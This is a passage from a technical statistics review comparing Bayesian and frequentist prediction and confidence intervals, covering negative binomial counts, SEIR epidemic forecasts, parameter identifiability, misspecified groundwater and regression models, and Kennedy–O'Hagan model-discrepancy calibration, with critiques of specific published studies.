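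Strong overdispersion doesn't explain the low coverage, although Hasan and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of estimating θ in that case. With μ = 10, coverage was good at θ = 0.1, the strongest overdispersion they tested, and poor at θ = 4. Coverage also fell with more data, from 76.5% with 20 counts to 56.8% with 200 when μ = 5 and θ = 1. Counting failed computations as misses can't explain these results either, since the interval widths come only from successful computations. Kenne Pagui and colleagues simulated the same values of μ and θ, and their maximum likelihood fit converged in all 10,000 samples of 20 counts. Their likelihood intervals for log μ had roughly 92% to 95% coverage.

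The most likely explanation is a computational fault. The search for θ may often have stopped at a very large value, or the program may have switched to a Poisson model when the search failed. The study's algorithm includes a step for reporting how often estimates reached a boundary. Those rates could confirm or rule out such a fault, but the published tables omit them and the code is available only on request.

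The fault doesn't appear in the study's two real datasets. For school absences among 146 children, the estimate of θ was 1.07. The likelihood-based interval for the mean was 5.33 days wide, and the Bayesian interval was 5.38 days wide. The Bayesian and bootstrap prediction intervals for one more child both ran from 0 to 61 days. For the mean of ten more children, the Bayesian interval ran from 7.6 to 28.8 days and the bootstrap interval from 7.8 to 28.7.

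The Bayesian advantage over the Wald interval still holds, because the Wald interval doesn't use an estimate of θ. The advantage over the other two intervals is less certain, even with μ = 1 and θ = 0.1. In that setting, when the sample size grew from 20 to 50, coverage of the likelihood-based interval for μ fell from 70.9% to 64.7%, while coverage of the Wald interval rose from 74.6% to 83.5%.

### Stronger rivals

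Statisticians already knew that the Wald interval does badly with such data. *Confidence Intervals for Negative Binomial Random Variables of High Dispersion* (Shilane, Evans and Hubbard, 2010) showed that the sample mean approaches a normal distribution slowly when overdispersion is strong, so normal and bootstrap intervals are typically too narrow. The paper proposed alternatives based on the gamma and chi-squared distributions and on Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the probability of large deviations.

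Hasan and Krishnamoorthy (2024), in *Confidence intervals and prediction intervals for two-parameter negative binomial distributions*, developed simple confidence intervals for the mean that did better than likelihood intervals in moderate samples. They also developed prediction intervals for the mean of a future sample, the target on which the Bayesian method did best in the 2026 study. Hasan is also the first author of that study, which cites the 2024 paper but does not include its intervals in the comparison.

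Better estimates of θ would help too. Kenne Pagui and colleagues adjust the likelihood equations so that each estimate is about equally likely to be too high or too low. The adjustment gave the best coverage of the methods they compared and worked in nearly all the samples where the ordinary search failed, though it still requires a sample variance above the mean. However, they tested only values of θ between 0.5 and 2 in their simulations with a constant mean, and they studied confidence intervals, not prediction intervals. For prediction, the R function *neg_bin_pi* already computes bootstrap-calibrated intervals for negative binomial counts.

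With 20 counts and θ = 0.1, a calibrated interval might match the Bayesian interval's coverage. But it is unlikely to be much narrower, because even a manager who knew θ would need an average width of at least 6 with the method described above.

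## Epidemic forecasts from a single outbreak

An epidemic happens only once, so forecasters can't count how often an interval misses across repeated samples, as Hasan and colleagues did with 2,000 samples from the same distribution. Forecasters fit a model to the first weeks of an outbreak and predict the rest of the same curve, which leaves only a few later days for checking their intervals. Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*, compared the two kinds of forecast this way on two simulated outbreaks and four historical ones.

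### A model of an outbreak

Their basic model, called SEIR, divides a population of N people into four compartments. S people are still susceptible, E have caught the disease but can't yet pass it on, I are infectious, and R have recovered. People move between compartments at these rates:

dS/dt = −βIS/N

dE/dt = βIS/N − κE

dI/dt = κE − γI

dR/dt = γI

An infectious person infects β others a day when everybody else is susceptible. People spend an average of 1/κ days in the exposed compartment and 1/γ days in the infectious one, so the first patient infects β/γ others, which is the basic reproduction number, R₀. Health authorities hear about only a proportion ρ of the people who become infectious, so the model predicts κρE reported cases a day.

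New infections eventually decline because fewer people remain susceptible. To forecast the peak, the model therefore has to estimate how many people have already been infected, which it can't do from reported cases alone unless the reporting rate ρ is known.

### Two ways to fit the curve

Both methods assume that each day's count equals κρE plus an independent normal error, whose standard deviation σ stays the same throughout the outbreak. The frequentist method has three steps:

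1. Find the values of β, γ, κ and ρ that minimise the sum of squared differences between the curve and the counts.
2. Run a parametric bootstrap, adding normal errors to the fitted curve to simulate each new series.
3. Extend each refitted curve into the future, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the curves on each day as the 95% prediction interval.

As described, the third step leaves out the daily noise, so it would give an interval for the underlying curve and not for the count, much like the shop manager's interval for μ. But the program used by Karami and colleagues, the MATLAB toolbox that Chowell, Bleichrodt and Luo present in *Parameter estimation and forecasting with quantified uncertainty for ordinary differential equation models*, almost certainly adds the noise. In the second simulated outbreak, σ is 5 cases, and 120 days of data would fix a curve with four parameters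 to within about 2 cases. An interval that narrow would contain roughly 30% of daily counts, but Karami and colleagues report frequentist coverage of 80% to 100%.

The Bayesian method uses the program Stan to draw parameter values from the posterior, under either uniform or normal priors. For the simulated outbreaks, the uniform priors ran from 0 to 25 for β, γ and κ and from 0 to 1 for ρ, the same limits as the frequentist search. With a uniform prior and the same normal errors, the posterior density is highest where the sum of squares is lowest, so the two methods should produce almost the same curve if the data are informative. When they don't, a likely reason is an error in one of the computations.

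### Two simulated outbreaks

Karami and colleagues simulated both outbreaks in a population of 100,000, starting from one infectious person, with κ = 1, γ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5. In the first, β was 0.5, so R₀ was 2 and cases peaked between days 60 and 70. In the second, β was 0.375, R₀ was 1.5, and the peak came around day 100. They fitted each model to five lengths of data and forecast the next 10 and 30 days. The table gives the share of those days on which the 95% interval contained the count, with the uniform prior for the Bayesian method:

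| Outbreak | Fitted to day | Bayesian, 10 days | Frequentist, 10 days | Bayesian, 30 days | Frequentist, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 43% |
| First | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| First | 70 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| First | 80 | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| First | 90 | 80% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Second | 90 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 93% |
| Second | 100 | 40% | 80% | 13% | 93% |
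| Second | 110 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Second | 120 | 90% | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| Second | 130 | 90% | 90% | 87% | 97% |

In the first outbreak, the Bayesian intervals did better, with 30-day coverage averaging 94% over the five fitting dates, compared with 67% for the frequentist intervals. In the second, the frequentist intervals did better, averaging 91% compared with 77%. Most of each gap comes from one or two dates. The normal priors, centred on the true values but with a variance of 100, gave similar coverage to the uniform priors.

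### Identifiability

Some parameter estimates were very far from the true values. In fits to day 90, the frequentist estimate of β was 10.09 in the first outbreak, twenty times the true value, and the Bayesian estimate was 19.22 in the second, about fifty times the true value. Karami and colleagues attribute the bias in one forecast to the frequentist estimate, but a wrong estimate of β doesn't by itself make a forecast biased.

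A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would determine its value. Every parameter of this model is structurally identifiable when the starting conditions are known. A parameter is practically identifiable if real data, which are noisy and limited in length, can determine its value, and here they often can't.

Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1. If E and I both grow in proportion to eʳᵗ, the second and third equations become (r + κ)E = βI and (r + γ)I = κE. Multiplying them gives

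(r + κ)(r + γ) = βκ.

The early counts show the growth rate r quite precisely, but many combinations of β, γ and κ produce the same r. The estimates that look absurd nearly all satisfy this equation:

| Fit | β | γ | κ | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outbreak, true values | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.175 |
| Frequentist, day 50 | 20.51 | 8.32 | 0.12 | 0.170 |
| Frequentist, day 70 | 16.16 | 9.54 | 0.25 | 0.166 |
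| Frequentist, day 90 | 10.09 | 5.91 | 0.26 | 0.171 |
| Second outbreak, true values | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.093 |
| Bayesian, day 90 | 19.22 | 13.67 | 0.25 | 0.099 |
| Bayesian, day 100 | 18.33 | 13.13 | 0.25 | 0.096 |
| Frequentist, day 100 | 4.79 | 3.57 | 0.31 | 0.095 |

A forecast can be accurate even when its parameter estimates are wrong. In the last row, the estimate of β is almost thirteen times too large, yet the average error over the next 30 days was 4.6 cases a day, when noise alone would cause an average error of 4.0.

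Weak identifiability also gives the uniform prior more influence than it seems to have. A uniform distribution from 0 to 25 puts 98.5% of its probability above the true β of 0.375. When a wide range of values fits the data, the posterior spreads over that range, most of which lies far above the true value. At day 100 of the second outbreak, the 95% credible interval for β ran from 5.3 to 24.6. This may have contributed to the poor Bayesian forecasts from that date, since parameter values that produce similar early growth can produce different peaks.

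### When the search fails

The frequentist forecast at day 70 of the first outbreak failed for a different reason. The least-squares search had not found the minimum. Over the next ten days, the mean absolute error was 196.7 cases and the root mean square error was 197.6. These are so close that the forecast must have been wrong by nearly the same amount every day. A smooth curve that misses by almost 200 cases on day 71 must also have missed by a large amount on day 70, inside the fitting period, where the noise had a standard deviation of 5. The true parameters would have fitted far better than the ones the search returned.

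The Bayesian results support this diagnosis. With the same data, the same errors and a uniform prior over the same range, the posterior interval for β was 0.38 to 0.64, while the bootstrap interval was 16.15 to 16.17. Because the bootstrap repeats the same search, its interval does not show how far off the estimate is when that search stops in the wrong place.

Karami and colleagues mention convergence problems as a likely cause, although they had started each search from 60 different points. That explanation fits the evidence better than their other suggestion, that priors kept the Bayesian estimates realistic while least squares overfitted the data. The uniform prior allowed all the parameter values that the least-squares search did, and a curve that misses the data by this much hasn't overfitted.

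A bad fit can also raise coverage. At day 90, the frequentist forecast was wrong by 34.5 cases a day on average, but its interval contained all ten counts. The interval must have extended at least 36 cases from the forecast, whereas one around the true curve would need to extend only about 10. Poor fits leave large residuals, which the method treats as noise, so the interval widens. Bad fits may therefore have produced both the 0% coverage at one date and the 100% coverage at another.

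The Bayesian computation wasn't always reliable either. At day 90 of the first outbreak, the credible interval for β was 0.44 to 0.47 under the uniform prior and 0.77 to 0.81 under the normal one. Both priors are nearly flat over these values, so the posteriors should have been almost identical. At least one run probably missed part of the posterior, even though Karami and colleagues checked that their simulation chains agreed. The two priors still gave similar forecasts.

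### Four historical outbreaks

The historical data are daily influenza cases in San Francisco and in Cumberland, Maryland, in 1918; fortnightly plague deaths in Bombay in 1896–97; and daily COVID-19 cases in Switzerland in 2020. For Bombay, Karami and colleagues added deaths to the model. For Switzerland, they split infectious people into reported and unreported, fixed κ and γ, and estimated only β and ρ.

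The table averages their coverage figures within each phase, as they define the phases. Each cell gives Bayesian coverage with the uniform prior, then frequentist coverage, for the next 30 days or, in Bombay, the next six fortnights:

| Outbreak | Early | Before the peak | Around the peak | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 52%, 51% | 0%, 0% | 17%, 3% | not tested |
| Cumberland | 71%, 86% | 90%, 97% | 91%, 81% | 100%, 100% |
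| Bombay | 25%, 17% | 33%, 33% | 33%, 17% | 83%, 92% |
| Switzerland | 16%, 32% | 10%, 7% | 0%, 0% | not tested |

Short-horizon results are available for only three of the outbreaks. In the preprint, the Cumberland tables for the 10-day and 30-day forecasts are identical. Their coverage figures are multiples of one thirtieth, so the results must be from the 30-day forecasts.

Karami and colleagues ranked the methods on errors and scores as well as coverage. Before the peak, they ranked a Bayesian method first in San Francisco, Cumberland and Switzerland, and called Bombay a draw. Around the peak, a Bayesian method ranked first everywhere except Cumberland. After the peak, the frequentist method ranked first in both outbreaks where they tested it. Early results were mixed. They conclude that neither method is best in every situation, but that frequentist point forecasts are usually more accurate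 and Bayesian intervals usually represent uncertainty better.

The coverage figures support the first conclusion but not the last. Averaged over all fitting dates, with equal weight for each historical outbreak, long-horizon coverage was 47% for the Bayesian method under either set of priors and 49% for the frequentist method, about half the nominal level. Coverage differed far more between Cumberland and Switzerland than between the Bayesian and frequentist methods.

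In San Francisco, forecast error depended heavily on the estimated proportion of infections that were reported. Daily cases peaked at 2,319 on day 32. With data to day 25, the Bayesian method with the uniform prior estimated that 74% of infections were reported. This implied that most of the city's 550,000 residents were still susceptible and that the outbreak would grow for weeks, and the 30-day forecast was wrong by an average of 8,127 cases a day. The other two methods estimated 1%, which implied that few susceptible people would soon be left, and their average errors were just over 700. With data to day 30, both Bayesian methods estimated 3% and had average errors of about 485, but the frequentist estimate rose to 100% and its average error to 7,416.

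In Switzerland, the first 22 daily counts were all zero. Fitted to the first 30 days, the Bayesian method estimated ρ as approximately zero and forecast almost no cases. Its intervals contained none of the next 30 daily counts. The frequentist intervals contained 90% of them, but only because they were extremely wide. The frequentist forecast was wrong by an average of 5,919 cases a day, although the outbreak never exceeded 1,468 cases a day. Its weighted interval score was 3,952, compared with 567 for the Bayesian forecast (lower is better).

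Long-range Swiss forecasts from later dates were even further off, with average errors of up to 53,000 cases a day. Part of the reason may be the population given in the preprint, 47,332,614, which is close to Spain's. Switzerland had about 8.6 million people in 2020. An oversized population delays the point at which the simulated outbreak runs out of people to infect. The model also assumes constant transmission, so it can't represent the restrictions of March 2020. Both faults affect the two methods alike.

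The assumption of constant noise probably explains part of the pattern across phases. Errors are small when cases are few, so intervals based on those errors are too narrow for the peak. Intervals based on the whole outbreak are too wide for the quiet days after the peak. In Cumberland, every method had 100% coverage from day 50 on. At day 60, the Bayesian forecast with the uniform prior had a mean absolute error of 2.81 cases and a weighted interval score of 4.13, compared with a score of 2.57 for the frequentist forecast. The weighted interval score of a zero-width interval equals its absolute error, so the Bayesian forecast would have scored better with zero-width intervals.

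### Priors informed by hindsight

For the two influenza outbreaks, Karami and colleagues centred the normal priors on β = 1 and γ = 0.5, which gives an R₀ of 2. They based this on published estimates of 2 to 3 for the 1918 pandemic. Those studies were done long after the pandemic, and some of the estimates are for San Francisco itself. A forecaster on day 10 of the outbreak would not have had estimates based on the complete curve. The Swiss prior similarly drew on an R₀ that researchers estimated with a related model after the first wave.

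A prior can legitimately draw on earlier outbreaks, but using later knowledge of the outbreak being forecast gives the Bayesian method an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. Comparing the normal priors with the uniform ones gives some idea of how large that advantage was. In San Francisco, the two had identical coverage at every date and both horizons, but the normal priors had a much better 30-day score at day 25 (635 against 5,988) because they led to the low reporting proportion. In Cumberland, the normal priors had lower average coverage (83% against 88%).

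The normal priors also didn't represent the later knowledge accurately. Karami and colleagues cite an average incubation period of two days for influenza, which would make κ 0.5, but they centred the prior for κ on 1, which implies one day.

### What ten days can show

A coverage figure of 40% or 100% in the simulated outbreaks is the share of ten days in one series whose counts fell within the prediction intervals. If the days were independent, intervals with true coverage of 95% would contain all ten counts 60% of the time, and five or fewer about once in 16,000 trials.

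The forecast errors on the ten days of an outbreak aren't independent, because every day's forecast comes from the same fitted curve. Suppose the curve is too high or too low by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 cases, the same for all ten days, and the daily noise has a standard deviation of 5. A correct 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(10² + 5²) = 21.9 cases either side of the forecast. In about 3% of outbreaks, the curve is wrong by more than that, and then the interval misses more than half the days on average. A slightly smaller error in the curve can have the same effect if the daily noise happens to push enough counts outside the interval. A perfectly calibrated method's intervals would therefore contain five or fewer of the ten counts in about one in 27 outbreaks.

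Adding more fitting dates helps less than it seems to, because the 30-day forecasts from days 70, 80 and 90 predict many of the same days, and each fit reuses all the data from the one before. The 0% at day 70 is good evidence that one search failed on one series, but we can't estimate from it how often the search would fail on other series from the same model.

*Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* notes that individual epidemics offer too few trajectories to distinguish reliably between forecasting methods, so it evaluates forecasts on many synthetic outbreaks, in addition to mpox data from five cities.

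### Fitted data are not forecasts

Two members of the same team later tried to explain when each method works better. Mohammed, Karami and Chowell (2026), in *Comparing Bayesian and frequentist inference in biological models*, fitted three models to four datasets. The first is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, applied to 21 years of fur-trade records for lynx and hares. The second is a growth curve for the cumulative number of cases C,

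dC/dt = rCᵖ(1 − C/K),

where K is the final size of the outbreak. They applied it to US cases of vaping-related lung injury in 2019 and of mpox in 2022. The third is the model with reported and unreported infections, which they applied to Spain's first COVID-19 wave, with transmission that falls after an intervention.

They conclude that the frequentist method does well when the data show the whole system, as in the growth curve, and that the Bayesian one does better when much of the system is hidden, as in Spain. However, every coverage figure and error they report is for the data used to fit the models, and none is for later data:

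| Data | Mean squared error, Bayesian | Mean squared error, frequentist | Coverage, Bayesian | Coverage, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx, fitted with hares | 35.9 | 13.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Hares, fitted with lynx | 8.0 | 22.0 | 100% | 90% |
| Lynx alone | 18.1 | 19.7 | 100% | 95% |
| Hares alone | 27.3 | 15.8 | 100% | 90% |
| Lung injury | 412 | 153 | 98% | 100% |
| Mpox | 399 | 150 | 98% | 100% |
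| COVID-19, Spain | 210,754 | 311,054 | 94% | 92% |

Coverage on fitted data is a weak test because the method estimates the noise from the same residuals used to check the interval. This makes coverage near 95% almost guaranteed. In the M-competition, intervals had roughly the right coverage on the fitted data but much lower coverage on the forecasts.

The errors are no more informative, because least squares chooses the parameters that minimize squared error on the fitted data. If its search succeeds, no other fit of the same model can have a lower error, apart from small differences in how a method averages its curves. The frequentist method's lower error on lung injury is therefore expected, whichever method forecasts better. The frequentist errors also have the lower total when lynx and hares are fitted together.

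The Bayesian method had the lower squared error in two cases, lynx alone and Spain. In both, its estimates were above the upper limits set for the frequentist search. For lynx alone, the limit on the growth rate of the hares was 1.0, and the Bayesian estimate was 1.20. For Spain, the limit on both the initial transmission rate and κ was 2.0, and the Bayesian estimates were 2.18 and 2.39. Wider limits might have reversed both results. The Spanish posterior is also uncertain, since Mohammed and colleagues required a convergence statistic below 1.05 but it was as high as 1.22.

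They attribute the pattern to structural identifiability. If only lynx are observed and the starting number of hares is unknown, doubling the hares and halving the benefit lynx get from each one leaves the lynx curve unchanged, so lynx data can't separate the two cases. In the Spanish model, daily cases depend on the product κρE, so with unknown starting conditions, a high reporting proportion and few infections can produce the same daily cases as a low proportion and many infections. A prior can favour one explanation, but the data can't confirm that it is the right one.

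But Mohammed and colleagues fixed the starting conditions when they fitted the models, and they found that this makes every parameter in all three models structurally identifiable. Differences in structural identifiability therefore can't explain the results of those fits. Poor practical identifiability might, because a nearly flat sum of squares makes the minimum hard to find, but the search limits might also explain them.

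The stated priors for the final outbreak size K also rely on hindsight. They are normal with a standard deviation of 10, centred on 2,632 cases of lung injury and 29,751 of mpox, and nobody could have known these totals so precisely before the outbreaks ended. The frequentist search, by contrast, allowed any value up to a million. The published estimates don't match the stated priors. For mpox, the 95% credible interval for K runs from 27,785 to 30,165, which is far wider than such a prior would permit and extends past its stated upper limit of 30,000. The mpox errors are also suspiciously close to those for lung injury, although the mpox outbreak was more than ten times larger, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

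Mohammed and colleagues advise using frequentist methods when data are plentiful and the model is identifiable, and Bayesian methods when data are sparse and there are hidden states. The advice is plausible, because prior knowledge matters most when the data contain little information. Testing it would require forecasts of data that neither method was fitted to, with priors that a forecaster could have specified when the forecast was made.

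## Wrong models in groundwater flow and regression

A wrong prior and a wrong model both bias a forecast. The bias from the prior fades as data accumulate, as the normal examples showed, provided the prior doesn't rule out the right parameter values. The bias from a wrong model persists because the model has no right parameter values for the data to identify.

### Where the posterior settles

Suppose a hydrologist records the water level in a well each day, relative to a mark on the casing. A neighbour pumps water on a random half of the days. The level averages 1 cm above the mark without pumping and 1 cm below it with pumping, with a standard deviation of 1 cm in each case. The hydrologist doesn't know about the pump, so she models every reading as a draw from the same normal distribution, with an unknown mean θ and a known standard deviation of 1 cm.

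No θ makes this model right, but some values are closer to the truth than others. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(θ) = ∫ p₀(y) log[p₀(y)/p(y | θ)] dy.

Here p₀ is the true density of a reading and p(y | θ) is the model's. The divergence is the average of log(p₀(y)/p(y | θ)) over readings from the true process. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the well, θ enters the divergence only through half the mean squared distance between a reading and θ, which is (2 + θ²)/2, so the model is closest to the true process at θ = 0.

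Together, n readings multiply the odds of θ₁ against θ₂ by roughly exp{n[KL(θ₂) − KL(θ₁)]}. The prior odds stay fixed while this factor grows exponentially, so the posterior concentrates on the θ with the smallest divergence. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives conditions under which the posterior also becomes approximately normal around the maximum likelihood estimate, which converges to the same θ. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by examples that a prior with some weight near the closest distribution isn't enough to guarantee concentration.

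With 100 readings, the hydrologist's 95% credible interval for the mean extends 0.20 cm either side of a value near 0. The true mean is either 1 cm above or 1 cm below 0 every day. Her 95% prediction interval extends 1.96 cm either side, so it contains the next reading with probability Φ(0.96) − Φ(−2.96), or 83%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A million readings would narrow the credible interval to 0.002 cm either side but leave the prediction interval's coverage at 83%.

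The frequentist plug-in interval from the same model, 1.96 cm either side of the sample average, converges to the same limits and also covers 83%. The bias therefore comes from the model rather than from Bayes' rule.

Either method improves if it estimates the noise. The variance of the readings is 2, so the estimated standard deviation approaches 1.41 cm, the interval extends 2.77 cm on either side, and coverage rises to 96%. The model still omits the pump, but the noise estimate now includes the pump's effect, much as the sample variance protected the Wald interval when counts were not negative binomial. This protection lasts only while future readings resemble the recorded ones. If the neighbour adds a second pump that lowers the level by another 2 cm, the wider interval covers only 41% of readings on days when both pumps run.

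Kleijn and van der Vaart were mainly concerned with credible intervals. The width of the posterior depends on how sharply the divergence curves around its minimum, but the error of the estimate also depends on how variable the data really are. A frequentist "sandwich" formula uses both quantities, and for the well it gives ±0.28 cm instead of ±0.20. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's own example, the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is σ. A 95% credible interval for the mean then covers the true mean 67% of the time if σ is 2 and over 99.9% of the time if σ is 0.5. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) extends the theory, for both correct and wrong models, to cases without the usual smoothness, provided that the log-likelihood is concave in the parameter and the prior is log-concave.

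The sandwich formula corrects the confidence interval for the closest θ, which is 0 here. It barely changes the prediction interval, because most of that interval's width comes from the model's assumed noise.

### Groundwater models

Hydrologists predict how wells and streams will respond to pumping by solving equations for flow through sediment and rock, whose properties they have measured at only a few boreholes. Their models are always simplified, and can be slow to run. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2014), in *A computer program for uncertainty analysis integrating regression and Bayesian methods*, compare the cost of three kinds of interval, counted in model runs after the initial fit:

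| Interval | Main assumptions | Typical number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear confidence | Linear model, normal errors | Tens to hundreds |
| Nonlinear confidence | Smooth fit surface, normal errors | Hundreds to thousands |
| Bayesian credible, by simulation | Few | Tens to hundreds of thousands, or more |

If each run takes ten minutes on one processor, 100 runs take 17 hours and 100,000 take almost two years. The extra runs don't protect against a wrong flow model, because even a method that makes few assumptions still assumes the flow model is right.

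In a linear model with normal errors, the cheap and expensive intervals are identical. Write the observations as y = Aβ + ε, where A is a known matrix, β holds the unknown parameters, and the errors have standard deviation σ. With a flat prior, the posterior for β is normal, centred on the least-squares estimate β̂, with covariance σ²(AᵀA)⁻¹. That is also the sampling covariance of β̂. Both schools therefore give a predicted quantity cᵀβ the interval

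cᵀβ̂ ± 1.96σ√(cᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹c).

Bayesian and frequentist intervals also agree under a normal prior if the frequentist enters the same prior information as extra observations. Lu, Ye and Hill made this argument for environmental models in 2012. They found that the intervals can agree for nonlinear models too, if the nonlinearity is mild and the prediction rises or falls steadily with the parameters.

Darcy's law gives a simple case where they differ. The flow of water through a square metre of aquifer equals the hydraulic conductivity, K, times the slope of the water table. Suppose the flow is 0.01 metres a day and the measured slopes average 0.005, with a standard error of 0.001. The estimate of K is then 2 metres a day, with these 95% intervals:

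| Method | Interval for K |
|---|---|
| Linear confidence | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| Nonlinear confidence | 1.4 to 3.3 |
| Credible, prior uniform in 1/K | 1.4 to 3.3 |
| Credible, prior uniform in K up to 10 | 1.5 to 4.2 |

The linear method replaces the curve relating K to the slope with a straight line, so it misses the long upper tail. The nonlinear method keeps every K that fits the slopes nearly as well as the best one. The credible interval depends on the scale on which the prior is uniform. With a hundred times as many measurements, all four intervals would run from about 1.9 to 2.1.

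Lu, Ye and Hill also tested the intervals on a complex synthetic aquifer, using models that simplified it. They found that the linear, nonlinear and Bayesian intervals performed similarly for each model, and recommended the less computationally demanding confidence intervals when model runs are slow. This is sound advice for saving computing time, but three intervals from the same wrong model can agree closely and all miss the true value.

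These are confidence and credible intervals for the water level or flow itself. They leave out measurement error, so a prediction interval for a gauge reading has to be wider.

### Whether a posterior measures uncertainty

Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position*, make the more radical claim that a posterior doesn't by itself quantify uncertainty. They start from the fact that Bayes' rule gives the weighting of parameter values that minimises the average misfit to the data plus the divergence from the prior. This optimisation doesn't consider how often forecasts come true, so they would treat the posterior as a weighted collection of models and judge its intervals by their coverage.

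The argument does not rule out that a posterior is a conditional probability. A posterior can be one and also minimise some objective, just as a sample average estimates a mean and also minimises squared distance. If the model and prior are right, coverage averaged over the prior equals the nominal level however one describes the posterior. The practical worry is better founded, because machine-learning models often have more parameters than observations, so the prior matters a great deal and nobody has a good way to choose it.

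Their remedy is to fit the model to one dataset and then recalibrate on a second, finding how far into the tails of the predictive distribution the limits must go for at most 10% of outcomes to fall outside. They tested this on a regression with 20 coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution. The noise had a variance of 4, which they treated as known when fitting the model. Each of ten repetitions had 30 observations for fitting, 30 for recalibration and 300 for testing. The prior for each coefficient had a variance of 2 and a centre between −10 and 10.

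With the right model, the uncorrected 90% intervals never reached 90% coverage, and their coverage fell to about 50% under the most extreme priors. Recalibrated intervals reached 90% when the prior's centre was between −5 and 5. Melev and Kauermann then generated the data with an extra variable that the model left out. Recalibration restored 90% coverage when that variable's effect was 1, but when the effect was 3, both methods stayed below 90%, though recalibration came closer.

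They plot coverage and width without tabulating them, but the set-up allows a direct calculation. The missing variable is standard normal and unrelated to the others, so it acts exactly like extra noise, raising the variance from 4 to 5 or 13. The approximate coverage of the uncorrected intervals should be:

| Model and prior | 30 observations | 60 observations | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
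| Right model, prior centred on 0 | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Right model, prior centred on 10 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Missing effect of 1, prior centred on 0 | 88% | 86% | 86% |
| Missing effect of 3, prior centred on 0 | 67% | 64% | 64% |

More data can correct for a bad prior but not for a missing variable. Using all 60 observations for fitting, instead of reserving half for recalibration, would by itself recover much of the coverage lost to an extreme prior. The 91% in the first row conflicts slightly with the report that uncorrected intervals never reached 90%, but with only ten repetitions, chance could explain a small shortfall.

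With 30 observations, the uncorrected intervals are about 10 units wide wherever the prior is centred. With the prior centred on 0, 90% coverage would require a width of about 11 units for a missing effect of 1 and 17 for a missing effect of 3. Melev and Kauermann attribute the failure at 3 to a numerical problem, that simulated draws from the predictive distribution don't reach far enough into its tails. The calculation supports this explanation, because the interval limits for a missing effect of 3 would have to lie 2.8 predictive standard deviations from the centre. That is about as far as the right model requires when the prior is centred on 5, where recalibration began to fail. Multiplying every interval's width by a common factor would avoid the search for extreme percentiles.

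Thirty observations are also too few for a dependable correction. The narrowest intervals that miss at most three of the 30 will cover a new outcome with probability 27/31, or 87%, on average over datasets. In about one dataset in eight, coverage will be below 80%. Melev and Kauermann acknowledge a gap of this kind, expect it to be small, and leave it for later work.

A stronger objection is that the missing variable lowers coverage only because the model fixes the noise variance at 4. A frequentist interval based on least squares and the same fixed variance would have 64% coverage when the missing effect is 3, slightly less than the Bayesian interval. If the variance is unknown, the prior 1/σ again gives the standard frequentist t interval. Its coverage is exactly 90% for a missing effect of any size, because the extra noise is normal. These intervals are wide, averaging about 22 units,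 because 30 observations provide little information about 20 coefficients when the prior doesn't help. The simulation is a good reason to check coverage and especially to estimate the noise, but it doesn't show that Bayesian updating fails to measure uncertainty.

### Modelling the model's error

Bayesians have a more direct answer to misspecification, which is to include the model's error in the model. In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed predictions that try to correct for any inadequacy the data reveal. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) gives their equation as

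y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

The computer model η has parameters θ, ε is measurement noise, and δ is the discrepancy, the systematic difference between reality and the model at its true parameter values. The shape of δ is unknown, so it was given a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over functions whose values tend to be similar at neighbouring points x.

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, explains what this achieves with an example he had studied with Jenný Brynjarsdóttir. A machine turns effort x into work. The model is a straight line, βx, and the true efficiency β is 0.65, but friction reduces the actual output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Without a discrepancy term, observations spread over efforts from 0.1 to 4 gave these estimates:

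| Observations | Estimate of β | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 |

The estimate stays wrong while the posterior becomes more certain of it. With unlimited data it settles near 0.57.

The coverage of a prediction interval from a wrong model depends on where the prediction is made. The standard deviations in the table imply noise of roughly 0.25. At an effort of 1.5, in the middle of the data, the fitted line is off by only 0.06, and a 95% prediction interval covers 94% of outcomes. At an effort of 6, the line is off by 0.4 and coverage is about 65%. At 10, the interval almost never contains the outcome. A check confined to the fitted range would not have revealed this problem.

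In O'Hagan's other example, the aim is to predict a peak, as in an epidemic forecast. An object placed in a hot medium warms and then cools as the medium cools, but the model has the wrong cooling curve. With 91 readings from the first unit of time, the posterior estimate of the peak time was 5.00, with a standard deviation of 0.47. The actual peak came at 2.24. Readings up to time 4, well past the peak, gave an estimate of 2.52, but the standard deviation was only 0.04, so the true value was still seven standard deviations away.

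Adding a Gaussian process discrepancy to the machine made the posterior for β much wider, though it still missed 0.65. Predictions at 1.5 became accurate and improved with more data. Predictions at 6 were acceptable, but more data between 0 and 4 didn't improve them, and predictions farther out were worse.

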